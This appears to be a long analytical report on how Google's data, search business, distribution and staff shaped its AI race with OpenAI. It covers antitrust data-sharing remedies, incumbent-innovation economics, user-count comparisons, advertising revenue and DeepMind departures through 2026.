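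Google does not use these records to pre-train the base Gemini models. Collins testified that the company considered doing so but concluded that the benefits did not justify the cost. Google had an interest in saying this, because the plaintiffs wanted it to share the data. But witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies did not use such data to train base models either, according to Google's summary of the evidence, which the District Court cited.

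A model could learn from click records that people who type a certain phrase prefer one page to another, but not how to prove a theorem or find a fault in a program, because the records contain no worked reasoning. Even for ranking pages, more clicks are not always better. Google trained RankEmbed, the ranking model behind FastSearch, on a hundredth of the data it used for earlier ranking models, and got better results.

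Interaction data has more obvious uses after pre-training. Google's search division writes AI Overviews with MAGIT, a version of Gemini that it trains on what witnesses called "Search data". The document that Google's opponents produced in court also listed "sessions data" from search. Neither the testimony nor the document makes clear how much of this data was clicks or how much it improved the answers. Interaction records can also help train a system to search. Michael Schechter of Microsoft gave the example of a user who asks Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, for a good pizza restaurant nearby. Bing receives few local queries, so Copilot might not produce the best query for that request.

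Records of conversations are probably more useful than records of searches for training a chatbot's manner and judgement. They include the whole request, the model's reply and what the user asked for next. OpenAI had far more of these records than Google, which estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app about 140 million.

Privacy also limits what a company can safely do with search records. A query about a rare illness from a small town can identify the person who typed it, even without a name. A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so training on raw queries could expose them to strangers. Removing the risky records loses a lot of information. When European rules required Google to share search data, its privacy filters excluded 99% of the queries.

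### Advertising data

Google's advertising data records what advertisers bid and which ads people click. Advertisers also tell Google whether a person then bought something, how long they stayed on a website, and sometimes whether they visited a shop or used a loyalty card. These records show an intention to buy, and Google uses them to predict which ad is likely to lead to a sale.

Very little of this data resembles the text from which a language model learns to write or reason. It could help a chatbot choose which product to recommend or which ad to show beside its answer, but a shopping assistant first needs information about what is on sale and at what price. Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, testified that a chatbot would probably get this information from a search index or retailers' databases. A competitor can make its own agreements with retailers. In any case, shopping questions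 were not yet a common use of chatbots in 2025, and the Gemini app did not show ads.

Google's promises to advertisers further restrict how it can use the data. Companies consider their sales records particularly sensitive because a competitor could use them to work out a company's strategy. Google agrees not to share these records without the advertiser's consent, and training a public chatbot on them would risk revealing them. Advertising has contributed to Gemini mainly through the money it brings in.

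### YouTube, scanned books and private mail

Google's report on the first Gemini models lists web documents, books, code, images, audio and video in their training data, but does not give the sources of the books and videos. YouTube is Google's most distinctive source. It contains speech, music and filmed demonstrations of practical tasks, much of which nobody has written down. YouTube's terms generally forbid outsiders from downloading videos in bulk, but Google has said it trains on some YouTube content under its agreements with creators.

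Those terms did not keep competitors out entirely. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4. At a normal speaking speed of about 9,000 words an hour, a million hours gives about nine billion words, or 12 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of GPT-4's estimated training data, so even a very large number of videos adds little text. The pictures and sound contain far more information, and they matter most to models that process or generate video.

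Scanned books could add much more text. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million. If an average book contains 100,000 tokens, the collection comes to about four trillion tokens before removing duplicates and poor scans, almost a third of the estimate for GPT-4's training data. But many of the books are still in copyright. A US appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google could scan books to make them searchable and show short extracts, but the ruling did not settle whether Google could train a language model on them. Other companies can also build such a collection if they can afford it. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, and in June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on books it had bought was fair use.

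Private mail and documents are the least useful for training, because Google promised not to train Bard on them when it connected the chatbot to Gmail, Docs and Drive in September 2023. If a user allows it, Google's chatbot can still search their mail, for example for a flight time, and use what it finds in one answer. This is convenient for people who already use Gmail, but it does not make the underlying model more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let users connect their Gmail accounts too.

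### What the court ordered Google to share

The plaintiffs asked the judge to make Google share much of this data with competitors. He agreed in principle, reasoning that Google had gained part of its lead in search data through illegal contracts, but he ordered much less than they wanted.

| The plaintiffs' request | The judge's decision in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Regular copies of data from the search index, including scores for quality and popularity | One copy of a list of web addresses, with duplicates, crawl dates, spam scores and device types, but no page text |
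| Click and query records behind two of Google's ranking systems | At least two releases, up to a limit and with privacy protection |
| User data for training Gemini models used in search | No sharing |
| The Knowledge Graph | No sharing |
| Advertising data | No sharing |
| Google's search results for ten years, at cost | Five years at ordinary commercial prices, for at most 40% of a competitor's queries in the first year |
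| A ban on almost all payments for search placement | Google may keep paying, but not for exclusivity, and no deal may tie payment to a placement for more than a year |

In refusing the plaintiffs' request for Gemini training data, the judge found they had not shown that Google's lead in search data made its AI answers any better. He also found that much of the advertising data came from advertisers rather than Google's users, and that the plaintiffs had not shown how sharing it would increase competition. He declined to make Google offer FastSearch results to competitors, although Google built that system for grounding.

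The default contracts brought Google more searches, and therefore more interaction data. The new limits also cover the Gemini app, so Google cannot pay a phone maker to install Gemini on condition that the phone maker excludes other chatbots.

The judge issued a second ruling on 5 December 2025 and entered the final judgment. Under the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of that date, companies must show each year that they still plan to compete in search or search advertising to keep receiving help. The judge expected established competitors such as OpenAI to do this easily. Google had refused when OpenAI asked for its ordinary search results, but a qualifying company can get them even if Google objects. The judgment lasts six years, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's summary, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

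The list of addresses would help a competitor find useful pages faster, but the competitor would still have to crawl, process and rank them itself. Turley said that data from the index would let OpenAI build its own index faster, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute argued that the judge had cut back the sharing of index and click data so far that it might have little effect.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but overturn the decision that let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states warned that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its past gains (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding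 and argues that it won its position fairly (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are also still fighting in the lower court over how to carry out the remedies, and Google says the government's demands go beyond the judge's order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

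### Leading models without Google's index

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all built leading models without a search index the size of Google's. If the index were essential, Google should have been clearly ahead by the 2025 hearing. The judge found that Google's models had no distinct advantage on factual accuracy or other technical benchmarks. He relied on Lorin Hitt, an economist who testified for Google, but the plaintiffs' own expert, Durrett, declined to say that Google's models were better.

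This is strong evidence that a lab can reach the frontier without Google's index. It is weaker evidence that the index doesn't help Google, because Google may have been behind in other respects and used its data to make up the difference. Google's competitors also had access to search. OpenAI used outside search providers and Microsoft grounded Copilot with Bing, so although they lacked the best index, they were much less handicapped than they would have been without one.

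Defenders of Google's advantage can reply that it shows up in particular kinds of question. A good index should help with today's news, local businesses, product prices and obscure facts, and YouTube should help with video. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, gave this view some support. When asked what a competitor would need to challenge Google as the default search engine on Apple's browser, he said that AI companies already had very good language models and mainly needed bigger search indexes. Apple earns a great deal from its search contract with Google, so he was not a neutral witness, but his answer fits what Turley said about rare queries.

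The size of this benefit is uncertain. Durrett said that better search results should lead to better grounded answers, but the judge found no evidence that Google's chatbot was superior for this reason. The closest measurement is of search itself, from the study of Bing, which estimated that access to Google's data on rare queries would raise the share of desktop searches in which users clicked a result from 23.5% to 24.8%. The gain might be larger on phones, where Bing has far fewer users to learn from.

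A better index also doesn't raise a model's score on a test taken without search. MMLU, on which Google trailed GPT-4 in March 2023, is normally run this way, so Google had to train a better model to close that gap.

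## The search business as an obstacle and as a source of users

Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA, ten months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but kept it from the public. A lack of chips or data cannot explain that decision, because the model already existed. A common explanation is that Google earned too much from search to risk a product that answers questions without a page of links and ads. But search also gave Google billions of regular users, and by 2026 it was showing them AI answers on a page they already visited.

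### Why an incumbent may hold back a better product

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a firm with no existing business to protect. If a new product takes customers from the monopolist's old one, the monopolist gains only the new profit minus the old profit, while a newcomer would gain all the new profit. Economists call this the replacement effect because the monopolist would partly be replacing itself. Arrow was writing about inventions that cut production costs, but the same reasoning applies to new products.

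Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that an incumbent cannot always count on keeping its old profit. If a newcomer is about to launch the product anyway, the incumbent has to compare having the market to itself with sharing it. Two competing firms usually earn less together than one firm would alone, because competition pushes prices down. The incumbent can therefore lose more from the newcomer's arrival than the newcomer gains.

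Some invented numbers show how both arguments can be right. Suppose a search company earns 100 a year and either it or a newcomer could launch a chatbot:

| Who offers a chatbot | Incumbent's yearly profit | Newcomer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| Only the incumbent | 110 | 0 |
| Only the newcomer | 60 | 30 |
| Both | 75 | 15 |

If the incumbent expects no newcomer, launching a chatbot raises its profit from 100 to 110, a gain of 10. A newcomer that launched one alone would gain 30. If the chatbot costs the equivalent of 20 a year to develop, the newcomer would profit from developing it but the incumbent would not, in line with Arrow's argument.

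If a newcomer will launch unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent gets 110 by being first and 60 otherwise. Being first is now worth 50 to the incumbent and still only 30 to the newcomer, so the incumbent should be willing to spend more. Gilbert and Newbery's result holds here because the incumbent's 110 is more than the 90 the two companies would get in total if the newcomer launched first.

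Their argument assumes that the firm that gets there first can shut the other out, for instance with a patent. Google had instead published the transformer design for anyone to use. Once ChatGPT was on the web, Google could no longer have the market to itself. In the example, its choice was then between 60 without a chatbot and 75 with one. That gain of 15 is a stronger reason to launch than the original 10, but much weaker than the 50 at stake before the newcomer arrived.

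Jennifer Reinganum added another qualification in 1983. If nobody knows which firm will succeed or when, and the new product is a large enough improvement, the incumbent again has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning its old profit while it waits.

### LaMDA and the hurry after ChatGPT

Google's position in early 2022 was close to Arrow's case. It had no serious competitor in search, and most of its search revenue came from clicks on advertisements. A chatbot that gives one complete answer leaves users fewer reasons to click on anything. *Google Is Winning on Every AI Front*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that Google had the technology, staff and money to make ChatGPT first, but delayed because Pichai was afraid of disturbing the company's main source of revenue. This is an outsider's judgement, made in hindsight.

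People at the time gave reasons beyond revenue. Carpenter had mentioned users' trust as well as revenue, and Google knew that LaMDA was weak on safety and accuracy. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI had no search engine whose reputation could suffer.

These motives are hard to separate, since people use Google Search, and see its advertisements, largely because they trust the results. The timing helps somewhat to distinguish them. Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and had not fixed the model's accuracy in that time. The main change was that holding back a chatbot no longer protected Google from competing with one, which fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument.

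But the risk to Google's reputation had probably fallen too. By February 2023 millions of people had used ChatGPT and seen it make mistakes, so a Google chatbot with the same faults would have been less of a shock. The hurried response is good evidence that competition changed Google's decision, but weaker evidence that Google had waited mainly to protect advertising revenue rather than out of concern for accuracy.

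### Putting a model into products people already use

Google could add its models to products that people opened every day, while a newcomer had to persuade each user to visit a new website or install a new app. The Algorithmic Bridge counted seven Google products with at least two billion monthly users each in 2025: Search, YouTube, Android, Maps, Chrome, Gmail and the Play Store.

To use this advantage, Google first needed a model that was cheap to run. Google handles about 13.7 billion searches a day, according to Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. If an AI answer added one cent to the cost of every search, Google would spend about $50 billion more a year. Battelle (2026, *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*) recalled thinking 18 months earlier that the cost would make it impossible to build AI directly into Google's search business. Google got around the problem with its Flash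 models, which are smaller and faster than its best ones. In July, Pichai (2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) said that the cost of an AI Mode response had fallen to its lowest level since launch.

Google then brought the models into Search in stages. It began with AI Overviews, which appear without the user asking for them. It later added AI Mode, a chatbot inside Search, and expanded it worldwide in October 2025. In May 2026 it introduced a search box that expands for longer questions and accepts pictures, videos and files. EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026) described this as Google's most significant search redesign in 25 years. By July Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, so people could move from an ordinary search into a conversation without deciding to use a chatbot. Nate Elliott, an EMARKETER analyst, thought Google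 would win by convincing people they didn't need to go elsewhere for AI answers.

In its other products, Google mostly offers Gemini as help with what the user is already doing. On Android phones, Gemini can replace the older voice assistant. In Chrome it can answer questions about the open page, and in Workspace, Google's set of office programs, it can summarise email or draft a document. A ChatGPT user might have to copy the same text into another window. The antitrust judgment restricts the deals Google can make with phone makers to promote Gemini, but not what Google builds into its own products.

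Reaching a large audience still took years. AI Mode had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. Pichai reported more than a billion monthly users in July 2026, over three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Google had the audience from the start, but it needed a product that was cheap and reliable enough to offer them.

Wide distribution also does not put Google's best model in front of everyone, although The Algorithmic Bridge expected that adding Gemini to all Google's products would give billions of people the best AI in the world for free. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that from 9 October 2026, free accounts in the Gemini app could use only Flash-Lite, the lightest version. Consumers had to pay for Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model that Google released a few days later.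 These free users count for little by the standard of released parity, because they cannot use the model that Google compares with OpenAI's best.

### What the user numbers count

Both companies say they have more than a billion users, but they count different things:

| Product | Users | Period counted | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Over 2.5 billion | Month | 2026 |
| AI Mode | Over 1 billion | Month | July 2026 |
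| Gemini app | 650 million | Month | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion | Month | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 500 million | Week | Spring 2025 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Week | September 2026 |

The figure for AI Overviews comes from PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, which quotes Pichai. Sam Altman gave the latest figure for ChatGPT on 29 September, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026).

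A monthly count includes anyone who used the product at least once in a month, so it is at least as large as the weekly count and can be much larger. If a billion people each used a product once a month, on days spread evenly across the month, the product would have about 230 million weekly users. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users therefore represent more regular use than the same number of monthly users would.

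People also become users in different ways. They have to open ChatGPT deliberately, whereas AI Mode is part of a search page they may have opened to find a shop's opening hours. Someone who asks AI Mode one short question and someone who spends an afternoon programming with ChatGPT can each count as one user. Adding Google's figures together could also count the same person several times, since one person may see an AI Overview, continue in AI Mode and have the Gemini app on their phone.

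The fairest comparison is between the ChatGPT and Gemini apps. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, and therefore at least that many monthly users, while the Gemini app had just passed a billion. ChatGPT was still ahead, but its lead was shrinking. Pichai said in July that the Gemini app's daily users had tripled in a year, although Alphabet's third-quarter results gave no daily figure.

Market shares also show Gemini gaining, but the size and date of the change depend on the measure. *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reported on 17 June 2026 that ChatGPT's share of the market had fallen below 50% for the first time. Figures from the research firm Comscore, cited by Rijo, put ChatGPT at 50% of the prompts that Americans sent to seven AI assistants that month, down from 70% in January, while Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not publish the size of its panels or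 a margin of error. Data from Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, put ChatGPT below half months earlier. Its share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026).

Although ChatGPT's share fell, its weekly users more than doubled between spring 2025 and September 2026. More people were using chatbots, and Google was attracting a growing part of the new use.

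### Has Google passed OpenAI, or is ChatGPT taking its searches?

Battelle argued in September 2026 that Google had "lapped" OpenAI. He said Google became the world's largest consumer AI application almost overnight after putting AI Mode into its main search service in May. Google estimated that AI Mode queries were doubling every quarter. The growth was more gradual than Battelle suggested. AI Mode was already growing quickly in 2025, and Pichai said it took about a year to pass a billion monthly users. But Google has probably passed OpenAI in reach if AI answers inside Search count as using an AI product, since AI Overviews alone have over 2.5 billion monthly users.

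At a dinner for journalists in New York on 2 November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT now handled about one-fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google. If he is right, OpenAI has made much more progress in Google's main business than Microsoft did with Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that Bing had only about 3% of the search market after more than a decade of effort.

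The claim is hard to check. Ehsan pointed out that Fry did not give a figure for Google's searches, a time period or a region. Reports also differ on what he counted as a search. Ehsan quoted him as including "basically anything" that people would once have taken to a search engine. Citing The Verge, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026) that he meant queries that trigger a web search and excluded requests to define a term or give simple instructions. ChatGPT often searches the web without being asked, so even the narrower definition could include requests that nobody would have typed into Google.

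Outside estimates are lower. Ahrefs put ChatGPT at 12% of Google's search volume in February 2026, and the search marketing company seoClarity put it at 7.5%, according to Ehsan. Much of the disagreement comes from deciding which prompts are searches. Ahrefs started from 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025, which is 18% of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches. But it also cited research by OpenAI and Harvard, based on 1.5 million conversations, which classed 24% of ChatGPT's use as pure search and 51.6% as asking for information or advice of any kind. Using these percentages gives:

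| ChatGPT prompts that count as searches | Prompts a day | Compared with Google's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Pure search only | 0.6 billion | 4% |
| All asking | 1.3 billion | 9% |
| Every prompt, including writing and coding | 2.5 billion | 18% |

ChatGPT has grown since July 2025, so these percentages are probably too low for November 2026. Even so, one-fifth of 13.7 billion is about 2.7 billion searches a day, more than all the prompts ChatGPT received daily in July 2025. Each of its 1.2 billion weekly users would have to average about 16 searches a week, in addition to their other prompts. This is possible if OpenAI counts every prompt that triggers a web search, but much less likely if it counts only the questions people would otherwise have asked Google.

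None of these figures shows how many searches Google has lost. Pichai said in October that Google's queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that most AI Mode queries were additional ones. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but both companies' volumes can grow if people ask a computer questions they previously did not ask. No public data can settle whether Google would have grown faster without ChatGPT.

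*Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026) put Google's share of the search market at 90% in June 2026, but figures of this kind usually compare search engines with one another and leave out chatbots. According to Ahrefs, Google still sends other websites 190 times as much traffic as ChatGPT does.

### What AI answers do to advertising revenue

Google's search revenue growth slowed during 2026, from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when revenue reached $63.35 billion. Schindler told investors that AI Mode was one reason for the slowdown, because it earned less per query than ordinary search. He also mentioned exchange rates and changes in advertisers' spending. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) noted that Google did not say how much less AI Mode earned.

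The quarterly filing shows that the slowdown in growth came from clicks rather than prices. Paid clicks, meaning clicks on advertisements in Search and other Google products such as Gmail and Maps, rose 8% from a year earlier, and the average price per click rose 4%, as Rijo reported. Together, these increases give about 12%, which matches the growth in revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, prices also rose 4% but clicks rose 11%. Since Google's queries were growing faster while growth in clicks slowed, people were probably clicking on fewer advertisements per query.

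That supports Arrow's explanation of why Google might have hesitated in 2022, since AI Mode earns less per query than the older search product. But without AI Mode, some of those queries would not have happened, and others would have gone to ChatGPT. Schindler argued that many AI Mode queries come from people in the early stages of deciding what to buy, which could bring in more advertising later. Google had not yet shown that this would happen, and it was still extending advertising in AI Mode to more countries.

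Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, was more pessimistic. Citing the New York Times, the article reported that search advertising had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time, and that a marketer had cut one client's monthly spending on Google search ads from $2,000 to $500. This cut may be part of a trend, but Google's total paid clicks were still rising.

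Search revenue grew even as its share of Alphabet's revenue fell from about 55% to just under 50% in a year. The share fell mainly because Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.71 billion, a figure reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If Cloud had not grown, search would have made up about 57%.

Alphabet's share price still fell 13% the day after the results, although investors also had disappointing profits and heavy spending on data centres to worry about. Six weeks earlier, Battelle had written that Google's strategy was working, "at least on Wall Street".

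ChatGPT had taken little of Google's advertising money by then. Fry said OpenAI's advertising business was earning revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year within 200 days. Google's search business was bringing in about $250 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Fry said most users did not seem to mind the advertisements in ChatGPT, and OpenAI planned to add pictures of sponsored products. OpenAI can experiment with advertisements without risking an older advertising business, while Google has to make money from AI answers on the same page that earns most of its search revenue.

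## Staff and organisation at Google and other large firms

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google had the chips, the data and billions of users, but no single team could use all of them to build a chatbot. Two research groups were training separate language models, and the managers of Search had other priorities. Google needed well over a year to combine this work. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple also started with enormous resources, but by late 2026 none of them had built a leading model of its own.

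### Turning a company's resources into one model

A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips for months, so a company has to decide which model to build, then take chips and engineers from other projects, whose managers usually want to keep them. Someone also needs the authority to release the finished model, even if it could hurt an older product.

Google had divided its work on language models between Google Brain, a research group in California that had produced PaLM, and DeepMind, a London company Google bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, wanted it to have more independence and negotiated from 2019 to 2021 to move its research into a separate entity, but Google refused, according to FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era*, an article by a forecaster who used to work at Google.

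Two papers from spring 2022 illustrate the harm that the separation between DeepMind and Google Brain could do. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they used, and that the best use of a fixed amount of compute was about 20 training tokens per parameter. A week later, Google Brain presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter.

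Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the approximation C = 6ND. At DeepMind's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. That model should have predicted text slightly better and cost about a quarter as much to run. Brain's engineers had started training PaLM before DeepMind published its result, but they would probably have heard about it sooner if the two groups had been a single team.

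Separate groups also have advantages, because they can test different ideas at the same time and one can notice what the other has missed. When a company puts all its effort into one model, a mistake affects more of its work, as happened with coding at Google in 2025.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

On 20 April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's launch, Google merged DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Pichai said this would "significantly accelerate" Google's progress in AI (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis called the new organisation "a single, focused unit" in a note to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023). Its leaders came from both groups, and a scientific board was to oversee its research (SiliconANGLE, 2023, *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain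 AI research groups*). Jeff Dean, who had run Google's research division, gave up management to become chief scientist and helped lead the work on Gemini.

The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", partly refers to Brain and DeepMind. In a 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*), the project's leaders said the two groups had needed to pool their resources in one operation to build a single model that could handle text, images and sound and serve all of Google's products.

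Google announced the first Gemini models less than eight months after the merger. That was fast for two groups with different habits and loyalties, although some of their staff had already begun working together on Gemini.

The merger left open who decided what to release. In April 2024 Pichai moved the remaining teams that built models in Google's research division into DeepMind. The team that ran the chatbot stayed in another division until he moved it to DeepMind that October, which put the model and the chatbot under the same management about a year and a half after the merger. Search still runs its own AI features. In August 2026 FutureSearch gave an 8% chance that DeepMind would take them over by the end of 2027.

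The merger also changed the work of DeepMind's researchers. According to a former engineer in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), many had joined to do open-ended science and now had to build products for Google. By April 2025 DeepMind had also introduced a stricter review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. These rules made Google less likely to give away another idea like the transformer. But researchers build their reputations on publications, and Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where AI researchers work, thinks the rules made DeepMind less attractive to them.

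DeepMind also used noncompete clauses, which kept some staff from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, according to Fortune (2025). Such clauses can delay the spread of what a researcher knows but not stop it, and they are unenforceable in California, where much of the Gemini team works.

### Noam Shazeer and the departures of 2026

In August 2024 Google paid more than $2 billion to rehire Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, and part of his team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* cites other reports that put the deal at $2.7 billion. Shazeer had left Google in 2021, after it declined to release the chatbot he had worked on, and co-founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. After his return, he became one of the leaders of Gemini.

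Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, after 22 months, to join OpenAI. Even at $2.7 billion, the deal equalled only about 5% of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Gemini 3 took the lead from OpenAI during his second spell at Google, so the money may have been well spent if he contributed even a little to that, though outsiders cannot tell how much he did.

Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. AlphaFold is not a language model, so these departures affected Gemini less directly than Shazeer's did. But Axios pointed out that a well-known researcher who moves can persuade others to follow.

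On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over Gemini and now reports directly to Pichai. Dean left the company the same day with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific research. Alphabet invested in it and agreed to supply its computing. Of the four Gemini leaders who had given the interview on its origins, only Kavukcuoglu was still leading it.

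Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that DeepMind engineers thought Google was shifting power from London to its headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. In either case, the person in charge of training Gemini now answered directly to the person who could settle disputes between DeepMind and the rest of Google.

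The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the changes might be less dire than they looked, since Dean and his colleagues had spent decades at Google and wanted to try something outside it. But the losses extended well beyond a few well-known researchers. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in such jobs for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring two for each one who left. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

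Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss in language models and related systems, because specialists in this field made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. However, DeepMind was probably still gaining specialists, because two people joined for each one who left. At that rate, 100 departures would include about 19 specialists, and the 200 arrivals about 31. The new specialists may have had less experience than those they replaced.

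DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including burnout and frustration at being behind. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Others objected to an April 2026 deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal.

Google cannot easily match the money employees might make from shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so an employee who joined beforehand could hope to become very rich. Alphabet has been publicly traded since 2004, and even a large grant of its shares is unlikely to multiply in value the same way. Google offered large retention bonuses instead.

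### Whether departures make a lab's models worse

The argument for blaming departures is that senior researchers know things that are not in published papers or code. An experienced researcher can tell which of many plausible ideas deserves an expensive trial, and can recognise early signs that a large run is going wrong. Kan and colleagues made this case in August 2026, writing that most of Gemini's best people in reinforcement learning had left, that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, and that its odds of leading again had "dropped to zero".

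Thibault Sottiaux left DeepMind for OpenAI in July 2024 after nine years at Google and DeepMind. He went on to lead Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, the field in which Gemini fell furthest behind. A year after he left, Google brought in staff from the coding start-up Windsurf to build a similar product, which had made little headway by August 2026.

The order of events weakens the case that the departures of 2026 caused Gemini's problems. In *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) reported in June that Google's models had already lost their top places when Shazeer and Jumper left. One DeepMind engineer traced the trouble to the summer of 2025, when Google concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating ChatGPT at conversation while its competitors worked on coding. By the time Google's managers saw the mistake, they were months behind. Some researchers then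 left partly because Google was losing.

Mike Frantzen analysed 157 frontier model releases and 171 staff moves. He found that, among labs of the same tier, those with more departures of senior staff later built better models, according to FutureSearch. He attributes this to other labs recruiting from the most successful ones. He thinks a lab's lasting strength lies in its system for training models and in hundreds of mid-career staff whom the press never names.

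If he is right about recruitment, though, the result cannot show that departures are harmless. Suppose one lab's next model would have gained ten points on a benchmark, but the lab loses several senior researchers and the model gains only eight. A weaker lab, which nobody recruits from, gains five. The first lab has more departures and the better model, even though its model would have gained two more points without the departures.

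Comparing labs of the same tier reduces this problem, but recruiters still prefer the best lab in a tier. Larger labs also have more senior people to lose and usually more chips. A model released soon after a researcher leaves may owe a lot to that researcher's work, so the damage could show up only in the next model. A more convincing test would look at people who left for reasons unrelated to their lab's prospects, as Turner did, but there are few such cases. Frantzen's result is still evidence against the stronger claim that a lab that loses famous researchers will usually fall behind.

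OpenAI's experience supports him on this point. It lost Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in May 2024 and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, that September. Between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, nine models set a new record on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Seven came from OpenAI and two from Google.

The prediction about Gemini soon proved wrong. On 28 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index, although Google had opened the model only to selected users. The ranking does not prove that Google could spare the people it lost. Pre-training of Gemini 4 began in late July, so Dean and Vinyals were still at Google during the preparations, and Shazeer had left only weeks before it started. Any lasting effect of their departures is more likely to appear in Google's 2027 models.

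### Meta and xAI

Meta lacked a search engine but had most of what Google had, including hundreds of thousands of GPUs, large profits from advertising and a respected research lab. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 came close to the top of Chatbot Arena. Its successor, Llama 4, disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which took second place on Chatbot Arena, but the version that the public could download ranked far lower. Judged by its publicly released models, Meta had fallen behind, even though it had more chips than the year before.

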